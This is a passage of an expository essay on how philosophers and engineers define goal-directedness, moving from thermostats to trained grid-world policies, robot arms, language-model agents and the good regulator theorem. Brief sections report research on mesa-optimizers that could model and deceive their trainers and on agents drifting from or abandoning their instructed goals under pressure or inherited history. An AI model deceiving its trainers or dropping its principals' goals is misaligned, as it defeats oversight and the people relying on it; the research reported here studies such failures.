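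The heater runs for another 20 minutes, until the house reaches 20.5 degrees. The house then takes 40 minutes to cool to 19.5, and the heater takes 40 minutes to bring it back to 20.5. This cycle repeats every 80 minutes while the weather stays the same. The attractor is a cycle of states, so a definition has to take the whole cycle, or the band from 19.5 to 20.5, as the target set. The only lasting effect of the push is that the house is now at a different stage of the cycle from an identical, undisturbed house.

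A second house has the same walls and no heater, so it rests at 5 degrees. If someone warms it to 12 with a portable stove and then removes the stove, the 7-degree gap halves about every 7 hours. After 26 hours the house is about half a degree from 5. It also returns to 5 from any other temperature.

Both houses therefore recover from every disturbance to their temperature, and the heated one just does so faster. If a crowd of guests warms the heated house to 28 degrees, its heater stays off, and the house cools as the unheated one would until it reaches 19.5 degrees.

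### Two houses when the weather changes

The houses differ when the outside temperature changes, which is a parameter change:

| Outside | House with thermostat | House without heater |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 19.5 to 20.5, heater on 17% of the time | 15 |
| 5 | 19.5 to 20.5, heater on 50% of the time | 5 |
| −5 | 19.5 to 20.5, heater on 83% of the time | −5 |
| −15 | 15, heater always on | −15 |

The heater can keep the house at most 30 degrees warmer than the air outside, so control fails when the outside temperature drops below about −10. It also fails on a hot day, because the thermostat cannot cool the house. An open window is also a parameter change while it stays open, because it raises the 0.1 in the equation. When it is 5 degrees outside, the heater can hold the target temperature until that number reaches about 0.19. A wide-open window raises it further, which is how the house got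 down to 12.

Recovery from parameter changes distinguishes the two houses only if the target is a fixed temperature. If the target is instead "as warm as outdoors", the unheated house follows the weather much as a missile follows a plane, and the heated house misses its target nearly all year. Another disturbance is then needed to show the difference, such as a wood fire that adds 1 degree an hour. The fire leaves the unheated house 10 degrees warmer than outdoors, and nothing in the house offsets it. In the heated house, when it is 5 degrees outside, the heater runs a sixth of the time instead of half, and the temperature stays in the band.

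### What each definition says

The 1943 paper first requires active behavior, in which the object supplies the energy. A boiler with its own fuel meets this requirement, but the small box on the wall does not, because it only controls energy that stays outside it. Rosenblueth and colleagues called a soaring bird passive for the same reason. So the object has to be the whole heating system, which is teleological because the error controls it. The boiler runs or stops depending on how the room's temperature compares with the setting. Taylor, quoted by Tugby, wrote that a thermostat "controls, and is in turn controlled by, temperature". The unheated house also responds to a difference, the one between indoor and outdoor temperatures, but it fails the definition because it supplies no energy. Any extra heat it gives off after a disturbance is heat that someone put in. However, it would qualify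 under Rosenblueth and Wiener's concession about the compass needle.

By Ashby's test, a system is adaptive if it keeps its essential variables, the quantities it needs for survival, within limits. A thermostat has none, since it lasts as well in a room at 10 degrees as in one at 20. The people in the house are adaptive, and the thermostat helps them keep their essential variables within limits, as a roof does in Ashby's example. The heating is also not ultrastable, because it doesn't change its own connections when they make it unstable, as a homeostat does. If an electrician reverses the switch, so that the heater runs above 20.5 degrees and stops below 19.5, the house goes to 35 or 5 degrees, depending on where it starts, and stays there.

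Sommerhoff's definition requires the response to match the circumstances because an earlier event shaped both. A fall in the outside temperature makes the house lose more heat and, by cooling the room, makes the heater run longer. To keep the house at an average of 20 degrees, the heater must run half the time when it is 5 outside and five sixths of the time when it is −5. Swapping those running times would give averages of 30 and 10 degrees. The thermostat matches the running time to the weather, so the heating is directively correlated with the weather. A heater on a timer that runs half of every hour also keeps the house near 20 when it is 5 outside. But like the marksman who always aims 1 meter ahead, it does not meet the definition, because its running time would have been the same in any weather.

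Both houses pass Braithwaite's test, because plasticity requires only that a system reach the same end state under more than one set of conditions. Combining starting temperatures of 12, 20 and 28 degrees with the four outside temperatures in the table gives twelve sets of conditions. The heated house ends in its band in nine of them and the unheated house ends near 5 degrees in three, so by this test the thermostat only makes the house more plastic.

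Nagel's definition requires one change to compensate for another. When the outside temperature falls from 5 to −5, the house would drop to about 10 degrees if the heater kept running half the time. The cold is therefore a primary variation, and the heater compensates by running longer. The heating also meets his independence condition, because with the thermostat disconnected, the heater can be on or off at any room temperature, as with his disconnected steam-engine governor. In the unheated house, the temperature difference fixes the flow of heat, which seems to exclude that house from the definition. But Bedau's reply about the shattered bowl applies here too, because the flow also depends on the walls, and with near-perfect insulation the house would hardly return to the outside temperature at all.

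On Bedau's account, the thermostat qualifies because a warm room is good for the people in it. It would still qualify in a house that stood empty for years if its owner had meant it to protect the pipes. The unheated house does not qualify, because matching the weather does nobody any good. A cellar that returns to a temperature that suits wine does some good, so to exclude it Bedau would need the same missing condition that he needs for the river.

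Heylighen's criterion is the flow of energy. The heated house stays far from equilibrium with the air outside only while the fuel lasts, and the unheated house is at equilibrium. Principia Cybernetica Web uses work as its criterion. A stable system returns by itself, whereas a goal-directed one has to intervene to hold a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium. Both criteria classify these cases as most people would expect. CLEA's *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, from Heylighen's research group in Brussels, is less consistent. It lists thermostats among goal-directed systems, but then reserves the term for resilient networks that produce their own components and act to maintain themselves, which excludes thermostats.

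Flint's definition, like Braithwaite's, accepts both houses. Each moves from a wide range of temperatures to a narrow target and does so again after a disturbance. In *The ground of optimization*, a ball in a valley is a weak optimizing system, and the unheated house is another. Flint also added scales that distinguish the two houses. The heated house is more robust because it withstands changes in the weather, and it has a part that does the optimizing. It is also easy to retarget with a small turn of the dial, while no small change gives the unheated house a target other than the outside temperature.

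### Thermostats with beliefs

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", attributed beliefs to a thermostat as well as a goal. He gave it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and the goal that the room should be OK, but no opinion on whether the heat was on. He admitted to doing this partly to provoke, and said that it brought only "modest intellectual benefit", because people understand thermostats perfectly well without it. The philosopher John Searle made fun of the idea in 1983, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints. Searle had once asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy listed the same three.

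Suppose a lamp warms the thermostat's sensor to 5 degrees above the temperature of the room. The heating now keeps the room between 14.5 and 15.5 degrees through every change in the weather it could cope with before. By the definitions based on return, the target has become 15, as it became 93 percent for the diseased kidneys. McCarthy also considered a second set of beliefs for the thermostat, one about what the temperature is and one about what it should be, and recommended the first of these for anyone concerned with errors in the thermometer. On that description, the thermostat under the lamp still has the goal of 20 degrees and wrongly believes that it has reached it. This description provides the standard of failure that Nagel's definition lacked, but applying it requires looking at the dial and the sensor as well as the room.

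McCarthy would still credit a thermostat with knowing that the room is too cold even if someone had cut the wires to the furnace, because that description helps whoever has to do the repair.

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind, holds that to have beliefs is just to be a system whose behavior people can reliably predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) calls the thermostat about as degenerate a case as could hold anyone's attention. He objects to McCarthy's list because the device has no concept of heat. With a different sensor and a different output, the same switch could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. So one can really say only that it takes something to be too F or too G and does K about it.

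Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. It gets an eye that can recognize shivering people, an ear, and enough knowledge of geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It chooses its fuel, finds the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition makes it harder to use the device for anything except heating rooms, until in practice only one interpretation of its states fits. At that point, Dennett says, it has beliefs about heat and about this room.

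Dennett's lectern example shows why the simple thermostat is at least on the scale. Saying that a lectern wants to stay at the center of the civilized world and believes it is there correctly predicts that it won't move. But we already knew that, so the attribution adds nothing. The unheated house is closer to the lectern than to the improved thermostat, because saying that it wants to be as cold as outdoors predicts nothing we couldn't predict from its leaking walls.

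The philosopher Jonathan Bennett set a stricter condition. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* he considers the claim that a thermostat closes its switch because it perceives that the room is below 65 degrees Fahrenheit and wants it to be at 65. *Folk-Psychological Explanations* allows such talk only where the pattern it picks out does not coincide with a single mechanism. An animal seeks food in many ways that have no one chemical explanation in common, so we learn something from "it wants food" that we would not learn from chemistry. A single thermostat fails the condition because the same strip of metal bends every time. McCarthy would answer that thermostats as a class measure temperature by various mechanisms, and that the pattern of beliefs stays constant across them. Both points are right, since the word "goal" is useful for comparing heating systems but adds almost nothing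 to the description of a single one.

### Whose goal it is

The most common objection is that the goal of 20 degrees belongs to whoever designed the thermostat or set the dial. Principia Cybernetica Web accepts that a thermostat has a goal but denies that it is autonomous, since its designers built the goal in and its job is to produce something other than itself. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which sets out a general theory of agency, goes further and warns against reducing goal-directedness to a target imposed from outside. It ties goals to systems organized so that their own survival depends on whether they succeed or fail.

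A goal can't be disqualified just because it was built in from outside, since Principia Cybernetica Web also holds that natural selection built survival into living things. Tugby separates the source of a goal from the thing that has it. He grants that a homing missile depends on the people who programmed and launched it, but on the cybernetic view its directedness is still largely intrinsic, because it lies in how the missile behaves. He counts his home thermostats and his snake plants as "arguably" goal-directed. On his account, treating a thermostat as goal-directed also makes sense of saying that its metal strip is there to gauge the temperature, since parts have functions only in relation to a system's goals.

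The lamp shows that the owner's goal and the heating's target can differ, since the owner wants 20 degrees and the heating keeps the room at 15. If the thermostat's goal were simply the owner's, the thermostat would be aiming at 20 and failing, and no experiment on the house would reveal that aim. One can avoid a dispute over which is the real goal by widening the system to include the owner, who notices the cold and turns up the dial. That larger system returns the room to a comfortable temperature even with the lamp on, and the dial setting becomes one of the things that change to keep it there.

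Including the thermostat would be a fault in a definition meant to capture what Taylor wanted, the desires and beliefs of a person who acts on purpose. These definitions imply only that the room will stay near 20 degrees as the outdoor temperature varies by about 30 degrees, and that something in the house makes up for the cold. This is true and useful to someone who wants to know whether the pipes will freeze. It also excludes the timer, which nobody could have ruled out by watching one mild afternoon. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), which grades systems on a list of features of agency, gives thermostats a setpoint "and little else". It credits them with partial feedback because they sense the effect of their own switching, and gives a scheduled rule none. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the thermostat as simple enough to have only one goal. Both assessments seem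 about right.

Calling the unheated house goal-directed is a bigger problem, because then the term covers almost anything that settles down. Braithwaite's and Flint's definitions include the house unless we also count how many kinds of parameter change a system can withstand. By that count, Dennett's improvements to the thermostat help it withstand more kinds of change, as well as connecting it to more of the world. A system that buys its own fuel can recover from an empty tank, one that checks the weather stripping can recover from a draft, and one that can see people shivering has a way to detect the lamp's effect.

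## Trained policies: what they return to, and whether that is their goal

A thermostat has a dial that shows its target, but many AI systems have nothing like it. Engineers train a neural network by adjusting its weights, which are thousands to billions of numbers, to improve its results at some task. Training often produces a policy, a rule that maps each observed situation to an action. The engineers know which results they rewarded, but several policies could have earned the same rewards, and these policies may steer toward different things.

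AI safety researchers illustrate this with a maze game in which an agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest needs a key. If the training mazes have many chests and few keys, a policy that heads for the nearest key will do very well. In a maze with many keys and few chests, the same policy may go on collecting keys it can't use. Its designers intended it to open chests, but if its goal is defined by where it keeps ending up, then its goal is to have keys.

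### Searching and steering

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses "mesa-optimization" for the case in which a trained network is itself an optimizer. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because it doesn't search. We can't tell from behavior alone whether a system searches in this way.

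Abram Demski, to whom Filan had credited the bottle-cap example, thought that this definition left out too much. In *Selection vs Control* (2019) he distinguished two things that people call optimization. Selection means trying many options, evaluating each one, and outputting only the best, as a program does when it looks for good settings for a neural network. Control means steering along a single path with no second attempts. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile. A chess program does both, because it searches through possible moves in order to play a single game well.

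A missile may calculate where its target is heading and still steer by a fixed formula, without comparing plans. Such a missile has no objective by the 2019 definition, although homing weapons have been a standard example of goal-directedness since 1943.

In 2020 Demski applied the distinction to trained networks. A mesa-searcher compares options internally, while a mesa-controller steers toward an outcome without doing so. One case discussed was a network that kept improving at a task after training had ended and its weights were fixed. A simple habit could produce this improvement, even though it looked like a learning algorithm inside the network. For example, if the task is to choose between pictures that give different rewards, the network could usually choose whichever picture had given the best rewards over the last ten steps and occasionally choose at random. It would then also recover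 from a parameter change, such as an experimenter swapping the rewards.

Mesa-searchers worry safety researchers more, because a system that plans could model the people training it and find ways to deceive them. But a mesa-controller could also push the world toward a bad outcome. The two can behave identically, since a network could in principle memorize the answers that a search would find. By the 2019 definition, only the policy that searches is an optimizer, even if both make the same moves.

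Definitions based on return avoid this problem because they require only knowing which states lead to which. They suit trained networks, since researchers often can't tell whether a large network searches. But they share a drawback with Nagel's and Braithwaite's accounts. Demski points out that judging a controller means comparing its actual path with paths it didn't take, and that its objective may not be written anywhere inside it. Researchers can measure it against various objectives, but there is "no 'correct' one to measure".

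### From a policy to its basins

A policy alone has no attractors, because it only turns situations into actions. An environment turns the actions into new situations, and the two together form a dynamical system. If π(s) is the action that the policy takes in state s, and T(s, a) is the state that follows when an agent takes action a in state s, then

f(s) = T(s, π(s))

gives the next state. When neither the policy nor the environment involves chance, each state has exactly one successor. If the number of states is also finite, every path must eventually come back to a state it has already visited, and from then on it repeats. So every starting state leads either to a state that the system never leaves or to a loop, and a computer can find all the basins by following each state to its end.

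Suppose a corridor has five cells in a row and the designer wants the agent to reach cell 5, where the run ends. The trained policy steps right in cells 3 and 4, but left in cells 1 and 2:

| Starting cell | Path | Ends in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pushes against the wall and stays | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4, 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | none | 5 |

The basin of cell 5 contains three of the five cells, or 60 percent. From the other two, the agent gets stuck at cell 1. If someone moves the agent from cell 4 back to cell 3, it still reaches cell 5, but if they move it to cell 2, it gets stuck at cell 1. An observer who saw only the agent's first steps from cell 4 could not tell that the border lies between cells 2 and 3.

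### Dash's grid worlds

*Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (Dash, 2026) did this calculation for real trained policies. The agents moved one cell at a time, up, down, left or right, on a small square grid. They got a reward of 1 for reaching the goal cell and nothing otherwise. Any cell could be the goal, and the network received the coordinates of both the goal and the agent, so one policy could learn to reach every goal.

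The network had about 17,000 weights and gave each cell a rating, meant to be higher for cells fewer steps from the goal. The agent trained for 500 games, moving mostly at random at first and less so later. After training, it always moved to the neighboring cell with the highest rating, which is called a "greedy" policy. Dash tested five settings: an open 8-by-8 grid with three different training methods, an open 12-by-12 grid, and an 8-by-8 grid with walls and a narrow passage. In each setting, Dash trained 20 agents that differed only in the random numbers used, known as seeds. For every agent and every possible goal, Dash followed the policy from every starting cell.

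In the main setting, the agents reached the goal within the 16-step limit from 44 percent of starting cells on average. The best agent reached it from 67 percent and the worst from 26 percent, although Dash had trained them all in the same way. Results also varied between neighboring goals. One agent reached (3,4) from every starting cell when that was its goal. When its goal was (4,3), it ended up elsewhere from most cells, and when its goal was (7,3), it never reached it.

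To predict such failures with little computation, Dash defined "local goal support" as the share of the goal's neighboring cells from which the policy steps into the goal. If the support is zero, the policy can't reach the goal from any other cell, because the agent moves one cell at a time and so must enter the goal from a neighbor.

Full local support does not guarantee that a policy reaches the goal from most cells. In the corridor, the goal's only neighbor is cell 4, from which the policy steps into the goal, so local support is 100 percent. Yet from two of the four other cells, the policy ends up at the wall. Dash's agents showed the same pattern. In the main setting, Dash predicted failure whenever support was 50 percent or less, and counted a goal as failed if fewer than a quarter of starting cells led to it. About 92 percent of the goals predicted to fail did so, and they accounted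 for about 93 percent of all failures. Even with full support, between 0.7 and 11.3 percent of goals failed, depending on the setting.

Dash then sorted all 7,760 combinations of agent and goal by their basins:

| Type | Share of cases | Average success | Average share of cells in the goal's basin | Average share in the largest other basin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-dominant | 17.4% | 94% | 94% | 4% |
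| Competitor-dominated | 54.1% | 7% | 8% | 73% |
| Fragmented | 24.5% | 24% | 25% | 33% |
| Contested | 4.0% | 55% | 56% | 39% |

A case is goal-dominant if at least 75 percent of cells lead to the goal. It is competitor-dominated if at least half of the cells lead to one other attractor and fewer lead to the goal. Most of the remaining cases are fragmented, meaning that the chance of two randomly chosen cells lying in different basins is above Dash's cut-off of 0.3. The corridor has only two basins, with 60 and 40 percent of the cells, but it counts as fragmented because that chance is 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48.

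The shares show what can happen but don't establish how common it is. Dash's agents had little training, and longer training would probably have produced more goal-dominant cases. Dash also needed a deterministic policy and a grid small enough to list every state, and most practical systems don't meet those requirements.

### When most states lead to a wall

In the competitor-dominated cases, an average of 73 percent of the cells lead to the same wrong place. That place is a small target set with a broad basin, and the agent returns to it when moved elsewhere in the basin. By Flint's definition, the agent and its grid form an optimizing system for the wrong place. By Braithwaite's plasticity criterion, it is also a better candidate for the goal than the cell that the designer chose. Dash calls these attractors "spurious", which makes sense only because Dash had told the network where the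 goal was.

A loop can also be a target under this definition. A thermostat's temperature cycles within a band, and people readily call that band its target. An agent that steps back and forth between two cells has an equally definite target set, even though nobody wanted it to end up there.

These agents stop where they do because each moves to the neighboring cell with the highest rating, climbing the ratings as the square-root program descended a curve. If an agent steps back and forth between cells a and b, then a has the highest rating of b's neighbors, and b has the highest rating of a's. Whichever of the two is rated higher is therefore rated at least as high as every cell around it. The same is true of a cell where the agent keeps pushing against a wall. Unless there are exact ties, a loop can't contain more than two cells, because the agent would step back if the cell it had just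 left were rated higher than the next one in the loop. The spurious attractors are thus local peaks in the ratings, as −√2 was a second low point on Flint's curve.

The agent can also be described much as McCarthy described a thermostat with a faulty thermometer. Its ratings are meant to estimate how close each cell is to the goal, so one could say that it is trying to reach the goal but has a false belief about which cells are closest. The agent can then be said to fail again, but only by referring to its internals and the purpose of its training.

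A parameter change can test whether the place itself matters to the agent. If someone removes the wall at the left end of the corridor and adds more cells, a policy that steps left in cell 1 will leave it, so cell 1 was an attractor only because of the wall. The intended goal may also be an attractor only because of how the environment is set up. Dash's runs end when the agent reaches the goal, and the analysis treats the goal as a state that the agent never leaves. Dash's basins show which cells lead to the goal, which is Braithwaite's plasticity, but nobody checked whether the policy would stay there, or come back after a push, if the run continued.

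### Disturbing robots in the middle of a task

Nobody can list every state of a robot arm at a table, so researchers disturb the arm and count how often it still finishes. Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, networks that receive camera images and a written instruction and put out arm movements. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining Recovery*, tested seven of these policies on ten long simulated tasks, disturbing each run once. They knocked the arm off course, opened the gripper so that it dropped what it was carrying, moved the object 12 centimeters before the arm reached it, or tipped the object over. Each figure below comes from 600 runs:

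| Policy | Arm knocked | Object dropped | Object moved | Object tipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 3.3% | 41.3% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 15.7% | 46.0% | 16.3% | 15.5% |
| X-VLA | 60.5% | 51.2% | 6.2% | 9.7% |
| π0.5 | 37.0% | 65.0% | 43.8% | 28.0% |

Averaged over the four disturbances, the seven policies succeeded in 12.8 to 43.5 percent of runs. X-VLA recovered from a knock better than any of the others, but almost never recovered when the object was moved. This is probably because it outputs 30 positions at a time, as fixed points in space, and takes in no new observations until the arm has gone through them. After a knock, the next position brings the arm back to its planned path. If someone moves the object, the arm still goes to where the object was. X-VLA therefore returns to its planned path, even when that path no longer leads to the object.

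Zhang and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real arm. It had learned from 100 undisturbed demonstrations of each skill. Without disturbance, it finished 19 or 20 of 20 runs. The team knocked the arm in one test, and an operator moved every object on the table in another. The policy finished 9 of 20 runs in one of these tests and 4 of 20 in the other. It carries out eight movements, which take 0.8 seconds, before it uses new camera images. During that time it can't correct its movements, like the striking frog in the 1943 paper, but over a longer period it can correct them, like the torpedo.

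*Retrieve to Act* (2026) tested how often GR00T N1.7 succeeded when an arm's joints started away from their usual position. The policy succeeded in 82 percent of runs at a total offset of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), and in 11 percent at 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees). These results roughly measure the width of the arm's basin, which has no sharp border because chance affects each run and success becomes less likely with distance.

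The disturbance can also come from the robot's own mistakes. Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, ran 320 trials of four policies on a cheap arm with imprecise motors. The rates at which the policies got back on track after something went wrong ranged from about 3 to 31 percent. In one kind of failure, the arm failed to grasp an object but still made the motions of carrying it. *PRTS* (2026) describes something similar in the policy π0 when people kept moving the objects it was handling. π0 mostly did not adjust to the changes and replayed the same sequence of phases, while the researchers' new policy recovered consistently. The researchers ran only about five trials per task and gave no success rates.

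When an arm goes through the motions of carrying an object it isn't holding, that is strong evidence against the simplest view of these policies, that the arm is trying to get the object into the box. The behavior better fits a policy that produces a sequence of movements, with the camera images mainly determining where the sequence starts. But recovery depends heavily on training. *RePO-VLA* (2026) added recordings of people guiding the robot out of trouble to the training data. With the largest set of recordings, average success under disturbance on two tasks was 55 percentage points higher than for π0.5. If having a goal means recovering from disturbances, engineers can make a policy more goal-directed by training it on more recoveries.

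Researchers can also leave the policy unchanged and add something outside it. Zhang and colleagues' method, CoRe, monitors the network's internal activity for departures from the patterns seen in successful runs. When it detects one, it goes back to the last recorded moment at which the activity looked normal and simulates how the policy would have continued from there. It then moves the arm and any relevant objects to a suitable point on the simulated path and returns control to the policy. In disturbed simulated runs, π0.5 succeeded 88.2 percent of the time with CoRe and 43.5 percent without it. CoRe returns the system to the policy's basin without widening that basin, but the policy and CoRe together have a wider one. As with the thermostat and its owner, which system counts as recovering depends on where one draws the boundary.

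### Disturbing language-model agents

A language-model agent carries out a task by calling tools, such as a search program or a booking system. Its weights usually don't change while it works, so its state is mainly the text in its record so far and the condition of whatever it is working on. A tool that stops working is a parameter change, and misleading text inserted into the agent's record is a state perturbation.

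The test in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) applies the idea of return almost literally. It makes one tool call fail, then checks whether the run ends in the same state that the same model reaches on a separate run without the failure. The target comes from the model's own behavior rather than an answer key, so an agent that makes the same mistake in both runs passes, just as a diseased body that keeps its blood at 93 percent water passes Nagel's test.

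Agents in 2025 were often poor at finding another route to a goal when the first one failed. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) gave agents planning problems in which some functions failed but another route to the answer always existed. The agents could usually find the right function at first, but when it failed they often did not try another way, much like James's iron filings. Training helps, as it did with the robots. In *PALADIN* (2025), ordinary agents recovered from 23.75 percent of tool failures, while agents trained on more than 50,000 examples of recovery recovered from 89.86 percent.

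No single number describes how robust an agent is. *AgentPerturb* (2026) compares disturbances in two sets of tasks. In one, changing the written procedures and adding redundant information did the most harm, while in the other, changing the user's messages and removing information did. An agent's basin can be wide in one direction and narrow in another, as Meyer's ecological examples suggested.

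Goal drift is an agent's gradual loss of its goal over a long task. In *Technical Report* (2025), agents worked through more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of text while competing goals appeared. All the agents drifted more when they were under pressure to abandon the original goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that most of the newest models resisted such pressure. In a stock-trading simulation, they kept following the instruction to maximize profits. But when the researchers started them with the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often adopted the drift instead of correcting it.

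In the last result, perturbing the agent's state moved it from one basin into another. The model was told to maximize profits in both cases, but whether it followed that instruction depended on the history it was given. A definition based on return can identify the agent's goal only if it specifies which histories count as starting states, and the model was most fragile at a kind of starting state that is easy to overlook.

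### Goals as predictions

One way to find a policy's goal is to see what it still achieves after a disturbance. Another is to test how well a proposed goal predicts what the policy does. Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure of this second kind in 2024, which Rajcic and Søgaard describe. Under this measure, a system is more goal-directed toward an objective the better its decisions can be predicted by assuming it is pursuing that objective. The score is lowest when its choices are completely random and highest when it always makes the one best choice. The main example is a mouse that may or may not be looking for cheese.

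A simplified version for the corridor shows how this differs from counting basins. The policy still has a choice in four cells, and guessing left or right at random would be correct half the time. The hypothesis that the policy is heading for cell 5 predicts a step right in every cell, which is correct in two of the four. It therefore scores zero, although 60 percent of the corridor leads to cell 5. The hypothesis that it is heading for cell 1 scores zero for the same reason. The hypothesis that it is heading for the nearer end correctly predicts the steps in cells 1, 2 and 4, and predicts no preference in cell 3, which is equally far from both ends. It scores an average of 0.75 bits out of 1, where correctly predicting a fifty-fifty choice is worth 1 bit. Lee and McShea's persistence toward cell 5 is also zero, because moving toward it in two cells of four is no better than chance.

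If one looks only at cells 3 and 4, "heading for cell 5" predicts every step and scores the full 1. So the score depends on which situations one includes, as it did for Braithwaite, and on which goals one tries. An observer who never thinks of "the nearer end" won't find it, and one who allows any goal can invent one that fits every move.

Rajcic and Søgaard, who doubt that anyone can measure goals objectively, argue that such a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system. Some of their objections concern goals the agent can't control. In a maze without cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random behaves exactly like one that is looking for it. MacDermott and colleagues give a score of zero whenever the system can't affect the objective. But zero is then also the highest possible score, so it doesn't distinguish the searching mouse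 from the wandering one. In another of Rajcic and Søgaard's cases, a mouse in a maze will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes, and whether it is pursuing the black hole depends on how one models its choices.

Another objection is that goals can be described more or less finely. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might or might not go after cheese that it could eat only tomorrow. Such variations are unlimited, and most of them predict the same steps through the maze. This is Scheffler's difficulty of multiple goals again.

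A system may also pursue a goal that it lacks the ability to reach. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a carefully planned robot arm movement picked up an upright moka pot only 58 percent of the time, and the gripper could not open wide enough to pick up a certain book that had tipped over. We learn nothing about a policy's goal when it fails at these tasks. Tom Everitt and colleagues have suggested first measuring what an agent can do, then comparing its behavior with the best it could have done with those abilities.

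Rajcic and Søgaard's last group of objections concerns settings with several agents. If two mice race for the same cheese and one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether this is a trick or a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other is thinking, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This case matters in practice because language-model agents increasingly work among people and other agents. But it shows that measurement takes a lot of computation, not that there is nothing to measure.

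The argument against objective measurement doesn't apply to basins, because anyone who follows Dash's policy from every cell of the same grid will get the same basins, whatever they think its goal is. The policy doesn't determine the choice of grid, the range of disturbances or the list of goals to compare. Trained policies also make one part of the old debate easier. Philosophers could only speculate about what Scheffler's dog would have done if the door had opened, but an engineer can copy a policy, return a simulation to exactly the same state and open the door. Many of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions about the mouse can be tested in the same way, for example by replacing the cheese.

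### Which goal each definition assigns

Suppose one of Dash's agents goes to a corner from most of the grid, although the designer asked for a cell on the other side. By Braithwaite's and Flint's definitions, the corner is its main goal. Nagel's definition probably gives the same result, because when someone moves the agent, its later steps compensate, and no rule of the grid forces the network to choose those steps. The predictive measure also favors the corner. Sommerhoff's definition is stricter. A policy that only steps up or left will reach the top left corner from anywhere without matching its steps to its starting point, so there is no directive correlation. If the attractor is in the middle of the grid, the agent has to step in different directions from different sides, so it meets Sommerhoff's definition.

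On Bedau's account, the goal is the cell that the designer asked for, because the designer meant the agent to be useful by reaching it, and staying in the corner benefits no one. DiFrisco and Gawne's account was about organisms. If training takes the place of natural selection in it, the goal is whatever earned the reward, and going to the corner is a misfire, as when insects lay eggs on car hoods. The agent is also an optimizer in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, though only barely. It compares at most four moves by a score that its network calculates. Its objective is a high score, and its designer did not intend the score to be highest in the corner.

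Under some definitions, the agent has no goal. It has no essential variables in Ashby's sense, because nothing in the grid can harm it. It fails Heylighen's energy condition, as do the Lenia creatures. It isn't teleological by the 1943 definition, because in most cells the difference between its position and the requested position does not guide its steps.

A robot arm uses energy and receives signals from its target, so more of the definitions apply to it, and they give it the same goal as long as it succeeds. They can give different goals when someone changes the instruction. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues told π0.5 to pick up a cube of one color, then changed the color partway through. When the change came early, the policy picked up the new cube in 87 of 100 runs. When it came later, the policy never picked up the new cube. Zhang and colleagues say that a policy in this position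 often locks onto the object it is already handling. In those later cases, the arm's goal by Flint's definition was still the old cube, because the new instruction had failed to retarget it. By Bedau's definition, its goal was the new cube, and it was failing to achieve it. Predicting where the arm will move next requires Flint's answer, and deciding whether to retrain it requires Bedau's.

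## What recovery reveals about a system's inner workings

If someone moves a cup and a robot arm still reaches it, the arm's controller might contain a map of the table and a plan, or only a good set of automatic responses. A definition based on return to a target counts the arm as goal-directed in either case. Several theorems connect successful behavior with what a system has to contain, though the best known proves less than its title suggests.

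### The good regulator theorem

Ashby's homeostat found stable settings although no part of it predicted which ones would work. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), he and the engineer Roger Conant later argued that the best regulators have to be models of what they regulate. They applied this to brains, arguing that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment to regulate successfully and efficiently.

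They took their setup from Sommerhoff. A system is in some state S, a regulator gives a response R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. In a heated house, S could be the weather, R the heater setting and Z the room temperature. Regulation is successful if the entropy of the outcome,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

is as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero when the same outcome always occurs. According to the theorem, the simplest regulator that achieves the lowest possible entropy gives one fixed response to each state, so that R = h(S) for some function h.

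Suppose the weather is cold, mild or warm equally often, and the settings that bring the room to 20 degrees are high, low and off, respectively. On cold days the regulator chooses high or low at random with equal probability, and low leaves the room at 10 degrees. The room is therefore at 20 degrees five sixths of the time and at 10 degrees one sixth of the time. The entropy is 0.65 bits, as in a similar example in *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*. Shifting probability from a rarer outcome to a more common one always lowers entropy, so the regulator does better by always choosing high on cold days, which brings the entropy to zero. A regulator that has already reached the minimum can therefore randomize only between responses that lead to the same outcome, such as using one or the other of two equally powerful burners. Replacing that random choice with a fixed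 one doesn't change the room's temperature and leaves one response for each state.

Conant and Ashby call this regulator a model because its responses are the system's states as seen through h. That is a very weak sense of "model". If a house is so well insulated that the weather makes no difference, the best setting is the same every day, and a heater that ignores the weather counts as a model of it. The proof also assumes that the regulator observes S directly. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator that merely passes on its input would then count as a model of a system of any complexity. Heating that reliably keeps a room at 350 degrees Fahrenheit gives the room's temperature very low entropy, so low entropy isn't the same as success in the ordinary sense.

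The main limitation is that h describes which responses go with which states, not how the regulator gets from one to the other. As Wentworth puts it, the theorem shows that such a regulator is equivalent to one that first works out the state and then responds to it. The actual regulator may never work out the state.

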